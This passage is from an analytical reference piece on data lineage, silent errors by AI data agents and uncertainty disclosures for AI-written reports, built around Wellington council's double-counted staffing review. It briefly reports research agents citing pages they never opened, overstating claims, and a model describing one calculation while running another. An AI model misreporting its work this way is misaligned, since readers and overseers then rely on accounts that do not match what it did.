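The same two weak rows can matter far more for a figure calculated from the headcount than for the headcount itself. If the benchmark for this team is 2 FTE, the list shows an excess of 1.5 FTE, the same amount as in the weak rows. A report that recommended cutting 1.5 jobs and noted that 43% of the headcount was uncertain would understate the problem, since the entire excess could disappear if those rows are wrong.

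An organisation that can estimate probabilities can also calculate an expected total. Suppose row c has a 40% chance of being a separate job, and row d has a 90% chance of still being correct and counts as zero if it isn't. The expected total is 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.45 = 2.85 FTE. The team has a 40% chance of reaching the 3 FTE it needs for an administrator, because it cannot reach 3 without row c.

Software for this kind of tracking exists. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a system that tracks provenance through database queries, including those that compute totals, and uses it to calculate probabilities. The system's manual on PGXN, a catalogue of PostgreSQL add-ons, gives commands that return the why- or how-provenance of a result. But people still have to supply the grades or probabilities, and a careless grade produces a misleading share even if the algebra is correct.

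### Recording files, steps and people

Row tags cover what happens inside a database, but a report also passes through exports, spreadsheets, prompts and drafts. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the body that sets technical standards for the web, describes this wider history. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a report. An activity uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. A staffing review could use the standard's main relations like this:

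| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Usage | The export of 3 March read the payroll database. |
| Generation | The export produced a staff file. |
| Derivation | The headcount comes from the staff file. |
| Association | An analyst was responsible for the export. |
| Attribution | The report is the consultancy's work. |
| Delegation | A language model drafted the text on the consultancy's behalf. |

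Under the standard's definition of delegation, the consultancy keeps some responsibility for what the model wrote. A record like this could also have shown whether the double count in Wellington's staffing review came from the council's data or from Deloitte's work with that data.

A process can use a source without deriving its result from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. A log may show that a model opened the personnel register, but the model could have taken every number in its report from payroll.

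The record also has to refer to a fixed version of the data. Clerks correct a hospital's booking system every day, so a link to the live system will soon lead to different rows from those the report counted. The hospital would have to keep a dated copy of the data or be able to reconstruct one.

The W3C standard lets users choose how much detail to record. "This report comes from payroll" is an acceptable record, but it would not help anyone find E2's second row.

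### What banks have managed under BCBS 239

Banks have had more than a decade to put lineage into practice. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many banks could not add up their risks across the business. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, published principles for risk data and reporting, known as BCBS 239. The topics include governance, completeness, timeliness and accuracy. The largest banks were supposed to comply by 2016.

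The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) provides the latest full count, using data from June 2022. Only two of 31 globally important banks complied fully with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31. Several banks still lacked complete data lineage, making it harder to detect faulty data. Supervisors rated each principle from 1 to 4, and the average rating rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

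Two out of 31 is a better result than it sounds, because most ratings were 3 or 4, and a 3 means that the bank needs only minor changes. If a bank had an 80% chance of a 4 on each of eleven principles, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 9% chance of getting a 4 on all of them. The Committee also suggested that some ratings may have fallen because supervisors had begun to inspect banks more closely.

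More recent findings describe the same difficulties but give no new count. The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, calls lineage a "challenging component" of the rules. It attributes this to old systems, data scattered across the organisation, and data flows that keep changing, so that a bank has to keep updating its lineage records. Some banks also struggle to produce accurate reports at short notice on unexpected questions, the kind that an AI assistant connected to an organisation's databases receives all day.

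The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that many of them did not regularly compare their own practices with the principles. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, quotes its admission that fixing the problems "is often costly, carries significant risk and takes time". Grant Thornton's *Resilience Redefined* describes a strategy for the whole banking system in the ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028, prompted by slow progress. (The ECB has since published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026).)

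Large banks have money for this work, and supervisors can penalise them for neglecting it, so most hospitals and ministries probably don't have better lineage. A small council might, because it has one payroll and perhaps 2,000 employees, while a global bank has to combine data from subsidiaries in dozens of countries.

AI could help with this tracing. According to the Committee's 2023 report, banks hope that new technology will map their data flows and keep the lineage up to date. The Committee says in its newsletter that using AI to combine risk data is still at an early stage and that the results depend on good data. In the meantime, it recommends treating figures from processes with known faults more cautiously.

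### Checks while an agent works

An AI agent that writes its own queries can leave a lineage record, because every step passes through software that can log it. Yan and colleagues built a system that uses this record to prevent some silent errors. They compared it with DS-STAR, the existing agent they had audited for such errors.

In the new system, the agent has to submit its work as one of eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. Each query must name its inputs and its output. The software records the size and columns of every table it has seen, and uses these records to check the next operation. In the task of placing two top-five rankings side by side, the check on joins works as follows:

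1. The agent submits a query that combines the two rankings without a condition for which rows belong together.
2. The software tests whether it can apply the check to a query of this form. If it can't, it skips the check.
3. It looks up the two tables in its records and finds that each has five rows. Without this information, it would also skip the check.
4. Since both tables have several rows and the query has no pairing condition, the result would contain all 25 combinations. The software refuses to run the query and sends back the reason, the evidence and a suggestion.
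5. The agent must either add a condition or state that it wants every combination. It chooses to match the entries by rank, which gives a table of five rows.
6. The revised query goes through the same checks before it runs.

Another check stops a query that searches for "United States" in a column whose only values are "USA" and "Canada". It stops the query only if the software has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a preview might appear further down. This restriction reduces false alarms but also lets some errors through.

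On the same 1,054 tasks with the same language model, the new system made 289 silent errors, 29% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. The number of runs that delivered nothing also fell, from 84 to 24, so giving up more often does not explain the drop in silent errors. The new system made 377 silent errors with its checks and feedback switched off, and 409 without the part that examines files before the analysis begins. The checks depend on evidence about the tables, which may be one reason errors rose so much without that examination.

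The checks also did not make the agent expensive. On one set of 104 tasks, it cost $1.16 in total and took an average of 89 seconds per task, compared with $6.38 and 636 seconds for the best competing system on those tasks.

Still, 27% of all tasks ended in a silent error. Among delivered answers, the share that transformed the data incorrectly, such as through a bad join, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. The share that used the wrong data or the wrong part of it fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect that a join has no condition, but not whether the user meant patients or appointments.

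The council's double count would probably pass too, because adding up the FTE column is a valid operation on a single table with correct column names. The agent can add the column correctly even though E2 is listed twice. An organisation could add its own check that no employee number appears more than once in a headcount, but someone would have to anticipate the error.

### Whether the computation fits the question

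A log can be complete and still record the wrong calculation. For this reason, Dutta and Moharir propose judging the recorded computation, or trace, separately from the answer. They give seven conditions for what they call trace integrity, which these failures from a hospital report illustrate:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The log gives a missed-appointment rate but not the period it covers. |
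| Executable | The log contains a written explanation and no query. |
| Schema-valid | The query names a column that the database doesn't have. |
| Operator-faithful | The question was about patients, and the query counts appointments. |
| Replayable | Nobody kept the data, so a second run gives another result. |
| Answer-consistent | The query returns 18%, and the report gives 20%. |
| Auditable | The system kept only the final answer. |

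The main measure is the share of correct answers that have an invalid trace. Suppose a query should exclude dummy bookings that staff made while testing the system, but doesn't. If there were no dummy bookings last year, the missed-appointment rate for that year is still right. If staff make 50 this year, the same query gives a wrong rate without warning. A hospital that had checked only last year's answer would have approved the system.

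In a test of 100 database questions, a small model answered 20 correctly in the simplest set-up, but 11 of those answers had invalid traces. With so few correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 31.5% to 76.9%. The checker also rejected some valid queries because it couldn't prove that they matched the reference query. The test therefore shows that a correct answer can have an invalid trace, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

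Dutta and Moharir also had the model write a plan in a fixed format before writing the query. The plan listed the tables, filters and formula so that a program could compare it with the query. With this step, the model gave 24 correct answers, 11 of which had invalid traces. The difference was too small to show that the plan helped.

In a third set-up, the model first summarised its intended steps in ordinary sentences. Of the resulting queries, 83 ran, but only 67 passed a test of whether the answer agreed with both the query and the summary. In the plain set-up, without a summary, 84 ran and all passed. The model sometimes described one calculation and carried out another, so a paragraph on methods in an AI-written report is a poor substitute for the query itself, although a stronger model would probably do better.

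### Citations as lineage for text

A citation is the closest thing to lineage for a sentence based on documents. It works best for a quotation or a copied number, which readers can find on the cited page. To check a figure that a model calculated, readers also need the query that produced it. "Source: payroll, March 2026" may be an accurate citation for a headcount of 1,784, but a reader who opens the payroll will not find that number in it.

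A citation can also point to a real page that does not support the sentence. The share of citations that support their sentences is easy to confuse with the share of sentences that have support. Suppose a report has ten sentences, eight of them with one citation each, and six of those citations support their sentence. Then 75% of the citations are good, but only 60% of the sentences have support. A system could raise the first percentage by citing fewer sources, leaving readers with more claims they cannot check.

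Some indirect evidence comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who tested research agents and found that GPT-5.6 Luna never opened most of the pages it cited. An unopened page may still support the claim, since the agent could have relied on an extract in the search results, but the agent did not read the rest of the page.

The same tests found many overstated claims, but an overstated claim can still have a good citation. The cited page may fully support the claim while another source contradicts it. A report with a perfect citation score could therefore still mislead readers by leaving out caveats and conflicting evidence.

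### What lineage cannot supply

Lineage shows where a number came from, not whether it is true. When an Army clerk typed the letter O for a zero and so recorded a truck that did not exist, perfect lineage would have led to that false entry. In the council example, the tags made it easy to set c to 0, but somebody had to know that E2 had only one job to see that the correction was needed.

Missing records are a bigger problem because they have no tags. Police in England and Wales once failed to record an estimated 19% of reported crimes. If every recorded crime had earned a strong grade, the share of the total from weak rows would have been zero, but the total would still have been about a fifth too low.

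Lineage also goes back only as far as somebody recorded it. Many old systems store the current value of a field but not who changed it or why, and people often move data between systems by email or by hand. A modern platform can log every step after the data arrive and still lack any record of the years before. In the US defence department's accounts, for example, the trail for some adjustments ends at a ledger entry with no supporting documents.

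Few readers are likely to follow the links to the source records. Suppose ten of a report's 100 figures rest on source errors and a manager checks the sources of five figures chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the five is wrong is only 42%, and the manager may not recognise the error. Links beside every figure could even make the report look as if someone had already checked it.

Access is another obstacle. Dutta and Moharir warn that traces can reveal sensitive details and need the same protection as the data. A council could let its auditors trace a headcount to individual employees, but it could not give the public the same access.

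Lineage may be most useful after someone has found an error, because a program can then trace which figures it affects. If a clerk deletes row c, the program can list every total that includes it and every report that uses those totals. In Wellington, searching forwards from the duplicated employees would have found the staff count, the excess of 330 and the estimated saving of $33.9 million. The council could then have recalculated all three without waiting for readers to notice the errors.

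## What AI-written reports should disclose about their data

Lineage would have helped Wellington City Council correct its figures once somebody found the double count, but until then readers needed a warning beside the figure of 330 about the staff list it came from. An uncertainty disclosure is a required statement, attached to a report or figure, of how reliable its sources are and how far the result could be wrong. Intelligence analysts, medical researchers and government statisticians have written such statements for years, with mixed results.

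### How other fields grade evidence

According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand checks on whether American intelligence reports "properly caveat" their judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, requires analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, such as accuracy, completeness and age. They must also state any assumption that a conclusion depends on, and explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong.

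ICD 203 assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55%. Analysts who also give a confidence level must put it in a separate sentence, because it describes the basis for the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has only heard that it is fair may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first has better evidence. A staffing review in this style might read: "The council is likely to have more staff than it needs. Confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody has compared the staff list with payroll."

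According to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because ICD 203 doesn't define them. A reader who sees "moderate confidence" in reports from two agencies can't assume it means the same thing in both.

Medicine has a more explicit procedure called GRADE, which many guideline panels use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for listed reasons, such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients, and can raise it for others, such as a very large effect. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on one drug may be rated high for blood pressure and low for survival. GRADE's summary tables show the rating beside the estimate, with the reasons in notes underneath. Reviewers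 can still disagree about whether a fault is serious enough to lower a rating, but readers can use the notes to see what they disagree about.

British official statistics carry a label that applies to the whole publication. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) checks them against the Code of Practice for Statistics, which covers trustworthiness, quality and value, and accredits those that comply. The Labour Force Survey, the main source of British employment figures, shows how these labels work when data are weak. In 2023 too few households were responding, and the Office for National Statistics temporarily stopped producing estimates from the survey, according to the OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026). The statistics were later labelled "official statistics in development", with their accreditation suspended.

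In *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* (2026), ONS directors McKeown and Woolford told the regulator that face-to-face interviews, larger payments to respondents and more interviewers had brought response back to roughly pre-pandemic levels. They said they would therefore drop the "in development" label, but would not seek accreditation again because they wanted to concentrate on a replacement survey. In *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, the regulator's head replied that the accreditation would change from suspended to cancelled, and that this did not reflect concerns about quality.

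The same letter therefore improved one official label and worsened another. Anyone who saw only the word "cancelled" would probably have thought the survey had got worse. A short reason beside the label would prevent that mistake.

The regulator handled dependent statistics better. Humpherson listed 20 sets of statistics from eight public bodies that would lose their accreditation because they draw heavily on the survey or a related one. They include figures on trade union membership, adult smoking and the Welsh language. Regional household income stayed off the list because the survey is only a minor input. A model that writes a report on smoking from a downloaded table would not have this information unless somebody attached the warning to the table.

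### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on data mostly concern the data that developers use to build high-risk systems, such as those for hiring staff or deciding on public benefits. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A payroll that a finished model reads to write a report is not training, validation or testing data. The Commission's summary at the top of the page is broader than the law because it applies the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems".

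According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system have a separate duty to make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. This clause doesn't mention accuracy. A staff list that includes every department could meet both requirements and still count 46 people twice.

The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act concentrates on the system's provider and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A reviewer who has ten minutes to check a 60-page report will miss errors even if they are aware of the bias.

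None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, a model that writes a general staffing review probably won't count as high-risk, although one that ranks individual employees for redundancy might.

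Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Developers must also put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output, but they have until 2 December 2026 to do so for systems that were on the market before 2 August.

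Two large exceptions apply to institutional reports. First, guidelines from the European Commission (2026) do not treat internal documents as published, and they give a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations as an example of text outside the rule. Second, published text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the sign-off.

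Under these rules, a review like Deloitte's would probably need no label while it was advice to the council. Once published by the council, it would need a label unless a person had properly reviewed the text. Deloitte says people sign off its analysis, so the published version might well have been exempt.

### What an "AI-generated" label leaves out

Labeling a report as AI-written does not show whether its data are correct. Suppose a hospital's register lists 40 patients twice, and a model and an analyst each write a report from it. Both reports give the same inflated total, but only the model's is labeled. If both reports are redone after the hospital removes the duplicates, their totals will be correct, and the model's report will still carry the same label.

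In the chain formula, the label doesn't affect s, r or f. It could raise c by making readers more careful, but experiments on AI labels have had conflicting results. The EU's voluntary labelling code (European Commission, 2026) describes the label as "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

The exemption for reviewed text addresses quality, but checking the total against the register would not reveal the duplicates. The hospital could then publish the report without a label, even though it overcounts patients by 40.

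Two details of the EU rules would be useful for disclosing caveats about data. The Commission's guidelines reject notices that people can easily overlook, such as those in terms of use that few people read. The labelling code encourages organisations to work with publishers and platforms so that the label stays with the text when others redistribute it.

### American and British guidance

The US government addresses uncertainty more directly, through its purchasing rules. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies to add contract terms requiring language models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Agencies may also ask vendors for features that cite sources or show where output came from. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

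This covers a model's behaviour, and a model can report only the uncertainty it can detect. A model given both payroll and the personnel register might report that they disagree, but one given a single tidy list with duplicates in it may detect nothing incomplete or contradictory. The memo also exempts AI that contractors use incidentally, at their own option, for administrative purposes. That exemption might cover a consultancy that chose to draft a staffing review with AI.

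Two other American documents cover parts of the problem. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order, calls for federal science to be "communicative of error and uncertainty", but a payroll report isn't science as the order uses the term. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. An agency that keeps them could reconstruct how a model reached a figure, but that wouldn't help an ordinary reader of the report.

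Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish descriptions of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and of the data those tools use. Each description covers a tool as a whole, so it could state that the tool reads hospital bookings but not that one clinic sent no data for March. The government's 2025 AI Playbook calls for meaningful human control at the right stages but leaves departments to decide what the person in control should check.

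### A proposed disclosure

The AI rules in force would not have led to a warning about the staff list beside Deloitte's figure. This reference proposes the following seven-field scheme for headline figures, meaning those in a report's summary or recommendations.

| Field | Who supplies it | Who or what can verify it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources, with dates and known audit findings | The department that keeps the records | Software for the dates, a person for the audit findings | Source error, especially stale data |
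| Rows dropped or filled in | The software that ran the queries | Software, by running them again | Wrong calculation, or a source error that cleaning has hidden |
| Conflicts between sources | Software lists them and an analyst explains them | Software for the differences, a person for which source is right | Source error, lost caveat |
| Assumptions nobody has tested | The analyst and whoever commissioned the report | A person | Wrong definition, lost caveat |
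| Range or grade | The analyst, using alternatives that software calculates | Software for the range, a second person for the grade | Lost caveat |
| Link to lineage | The software that ran the queries | Software, by repeating the calculation on saved data | Wrong calculation, fabrication |
| Named checker, with what they checked | The checker | A colleague, with help from access logs | A missed error of any kind, when everyone assumed that somebody else had looked |

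Every field needs to distinguish "none found" from "not checked". If the conflicts field is blank, a reader can't tell whether two sources agreed or nobody compared them. An entry such as "payroll and personnel register compared on 3 March, 70 employees differ" is useful even to someone who knows nothing about either system. "No comparison made" is also useful, because a reviewer then knows what to do next.

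The report should give the row counts along with their effect on the result, which depends on the question. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes are blank, the missed-appointment rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. The blanks don't change the number of appointments the hospital booked, so a report on bookings could leave them out of its short caveat.

Software can also check a report for internal conflicts. Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, gives an example from a report that EY Canada withdrew in May 2026. Its executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50% of them unused. Later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A program that compared the two statements could have caught the conflict without any outside data. Ghani wants reviewers to check inputs and sources by hand, compare the figures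 in the output, tag the AI-written parts, and assess how confident they are in the result.

A range and a grade do different jobs, much like likelihood and confidence in ICD 203. The range shows how far known problems could move the figure. The grade shows how well anyone has looked for unknown ones. To avoid the inconsistency that troubled the intelligence agencies, the scheme defines three grades:

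- **Strong:** somebody has checked the records against an independent source within the past year, and no known problem could change the decision.
- **Moderate:** somebody has made that check, but a known problem could change the scale of the decision, such as how many jobs to cut.
- **Weak:** nobody has made that check, or a known problem could reverse the decision.

The grade depends on both the figure and how the report uses it. GAO similarly judges data by the finding they have to support.

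### Keeping the caveat with the figure

A full disclosure would take up half a page, which is too much to put beside every headline figure. The seven fields can go in an appendix or behind a link, but each figure also needs a caveat of perhaps 20 words, in the same sentence or table cell, that gives the grade and the problem with the largest effect.

The short caveat has to stay with its figure when someone summarises the report. An organisation could give each headline figure an identifier and store the figure and its caveat together under that identifier. When a model or a person drafts a briefing, software would search the draft for the stored figures and return it if any appeared without their caveats. The software would also need to recognise reworded figures, such as "a fifth" for 20%, and would sometimes fail to do so.

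Software that restored only some of the lost caveats would still help. In the earlier example of a report rewritten four times, each rewrite kept 80% of caveats, so 41% reached the final briefing. If the software restored 90% of the caveats lost in each rewrite, 98% would remain each time and 92% would reach the final briefing. For an organisation that initially flags 80% of its unrepaired errors, the share of figures used with an unnoticed error would fall from 12.1% to 4.7%.

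Newspapers and opposition politicians would be free to ignore the rule. The best protection against this is to make the caveat hard to separate from the number. If a council publishes "between 200 and 370", journalists have no single figure to put in a headline, though some would choose the larger one.

A sign-off should also lapse if the figures or caveats change afterwards, on the model of the EU's rule about AI edits. Otherwise the checker's name could appear on text they never saw.

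### The disclosure for the Wellington figure

The next table fills in the form for the 330 surplus staff. The first column of entries shows what Deloitte could have disclosed in November 2025, and the second shows what the council could have added in September 2026. Some entries are guesses, marked "presumably", because Deloitte's working papers are not public.

| Field | November 2025 | September 2026 |
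|---|---|---|
| Sources | Council lists of staff and vacant roles, date unpublished; Taxpayers' Union data on staffing, about three years old | No newer comparison data |
| Rows dropped or filled in | Roles with "project" in the title assumed to be duplicate jobs, number unpublished | Number still unpublished |
| Conflicts | Presumably no comparison between the staff count and payroll | Some employees counted again under vacant roles |
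| Untested assumptions | The number of households measures a council's workload; staffing at comparison councils has not changed since the data were collected | Both still untested |
| Range or grade | No range; weak | 284 after the council's correction, or roughly 200 to 370 if the benchmark is out by 6%; weak |
| Lineage | A link to the rows in the staff count, open to the council and its auditors | A link to the recalculation |
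| Checker | Somebody at Deloitte, name unpublished | The official responsible for the council's paper |

The range in the second column is only an illustration. It shows what happens if the benchmark moves by 6%, the amount Wellington's own workforce changed in one year. The surplus of 284 positions would then shift by about 87 either way, to between 197 and 371. The range leaves out the doubt about households, which nobody can express as a percentage. The council workers' union, PSA, pointed out that Wellington runs city safety programmes and services for homeless people that many other councils don't. If the benchmark allowed for these, the surplus might shrink a great deal or disappear, so the grade stays at weak after the correction.

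In November 2025, the short caveat could have read "330 (weak: staff count not compared with payroll, comparison data three years old)". Unlike the report's general warning, this would have shown the council which list to check. It would not have revealed the double count by itself, but searching the list for repeated employee numbers might have taken an afternoon.

The form would also have kept the later argument focused on the data. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that when journalists asked the mayor's office about his remark that AI had written much of the report, the office referred them to the council paper on the data errors. The council could confirm and correct the errors in the staff count regardless of who had written the text.

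The $33.9 million saving would need its own disclosure. It depends on the staff count of 330, so it has all the same problems, and it also assumes that all employees earned a full-time salary. Under the OSR's approach, a correction to the staff count would automatically require a review of the saving.

### Objections

The most common complaint about disclosure is that it turns into boilerplate, with lawyers writing one paragraph to fit every report and readers learning to skip it. Deloitte's small print was somewhat like this. Under ICD 203, analysts should avoid boilerplate when they explain why a judgement has changed, but a rule can't ensure that they think about what they write. One practical test would be to delete any caveat that could appear unchanged in last month's report on a different subject. This would remove "Data may contain errors" but keep "North clinic sent no data for March".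 Software could also flag wording that recurs across an organisation's reports, although caveats about faults that persist should stay in.

Ranges can create false precision. "Between 197 and 371" looks like the output of a statistical method, when in fact someone borrowed a percentage from another dataset. Rounding to "roughly 200 to 370" helps a little, but stating what the range leaves out helps more. An analyst with no basis for a range should give only a grade. A strong grade may make reviewers less careful, since people in a fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the figures with strong grades as well as those with weak ones.

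Cost is a serious objection for small organisations. Software that already logs its queries can fill in the row counts and the lineage link at almost no cost, but recording assumptions and audit findings takes staff time. In the original example for the chain formula, raising the share of errors flagged in a report from 30% to 50% lowers the share of figures used with an unnoticed error from 12.6% to 9%. If the disclosure costs $200 per headline figure, it pays for itself when the average unnoticed error does more than about $5,600 of damage (200 divided by 0.036). A wrong figure in a weekly newsletter won't do that much damage, but one used to decide how many people lose their jobs easily could. For Wellington, ten hours of checking at an assumed $200 an hour would have added less than half a per cent to the review's cost of $435,000.

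Officials who fear blame may disclose too much. If every figure is "weak", nobody can hold the author responsible for any of them, and the manager still has to decide. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It would help to limit the short caveat to the problem with the largest effect, and to record how often figures of each grade turn out to be wrong. Suppose that a council audits 50 randomly chosen figures of each grade. If it has to correct 20 of the weak ones and two of the strong ones, its grades are informative. If it has to correct ten of each, its staff are handing out grades to protect themselves. The sample has to be random because people otherwise check the weak figures more often and find more errors in them.

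Language models make empty caveats easier to produce, because a model asked to complete an "untested assumptions" field will always write something plausible. The proposal therefore lets the model word a caveat but not originate one. Every entry has to cite a logged event, such as a query that dropped 100 rows, or a named person who raised the doubt. Entries that cite neither are deleted. This rule would occasionally delete a good observation by the model, so it would be sensible to first show unsupported entries to the analyst, who could investigate and adopt them.

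The duty to disclose should depend on the figure and what people will use it for, whether or not AI wrote the report. Consultants and software firms could fairly object to a duty that applied only to AI-written reports, since source errors mislead readers whoever writes the report. Exempting human work would also create an easy loophole, because a firm could have an employee rewrite the model's draft. It may still make sense to start with AI-written reports, because the software can record most of the fields automatically and one system can produce thousands of reports from the same faulty table. An analyst with a spreadsheet would have to fill in the same fields by hand, so a shorter form may be better for analysts at first.

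Some of the information is also sensitive: an audit finding may describe a security hole, and a list of dropped rows may identify patients. The organisation could publish the short caveat and the grade, and show the full entries only to managers and auditors. If it withholds the reason for a weak grade, it should at least say so.

### Matching the duty to the stakes

Three levels of disclosure would probably be enough. For routine internal figures, such as weekly appointment counts, the software would fill in the sources, row counts and lineage link, and staff would write nothing. A report that guides ordinary spending would need all seven fields for each headline figure. If a decision would close a clinic or cut jobs, someone who did not work on the report would also have to check at least the most important figure against payments, contracts or a physical count.

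The level of disclosure should depend on the decision being made, because the same figure can be used for several decisions. A count of missed appointments may appear harmlessly in a weekly table for a year until a manager uses it to justify closing a clinic. The manager needs fuller disclosure before acting. Organisations will often overlook this change in use, so the weekly table should state that nobody has checked its figures for use in major decisions.

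### How to test it

No study described so far has tested such a disclosure, and general warnings have done little in related experiments. A pilot should come before any law requiring one. It could use reports built on old records in which auditors have since identified errors, so that the researchers know which figures are wrong. Each manager would make a realistic decision from one report, with access to the underlying records. One group would get the report alone, another would also get the seven fields in an appendix, and a third would get both the appendix and the short caveats beside the figures. In each group, analysts would write half of the reports and a model would write the other half, to test whether human reports need the disclosure as much.

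If managers catch 25% of the errors without a disclosure and 40% with the short caveats, the researchers would need about 150 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also include correct figures and count how often managers reject them, because a caveat that makes people distrust everything would raise the detection rate but lead to worse decisions.

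Researchers need to test the people who fill in the form as well as those who read it. Analysts and models could complete disclosures for the same records before seeing the auditors' findings. Comparing their entries with those findings would give a direct estimate of f for both and show what share of their caveats describe no real fault. The researchers could then ask other staff to turn each report into a one-page briefing, and count the caveats that remain. If analysts and models leave most of the known faults out of the form, placing the caveats better won't help, and the money would be better spent on repairing the records.
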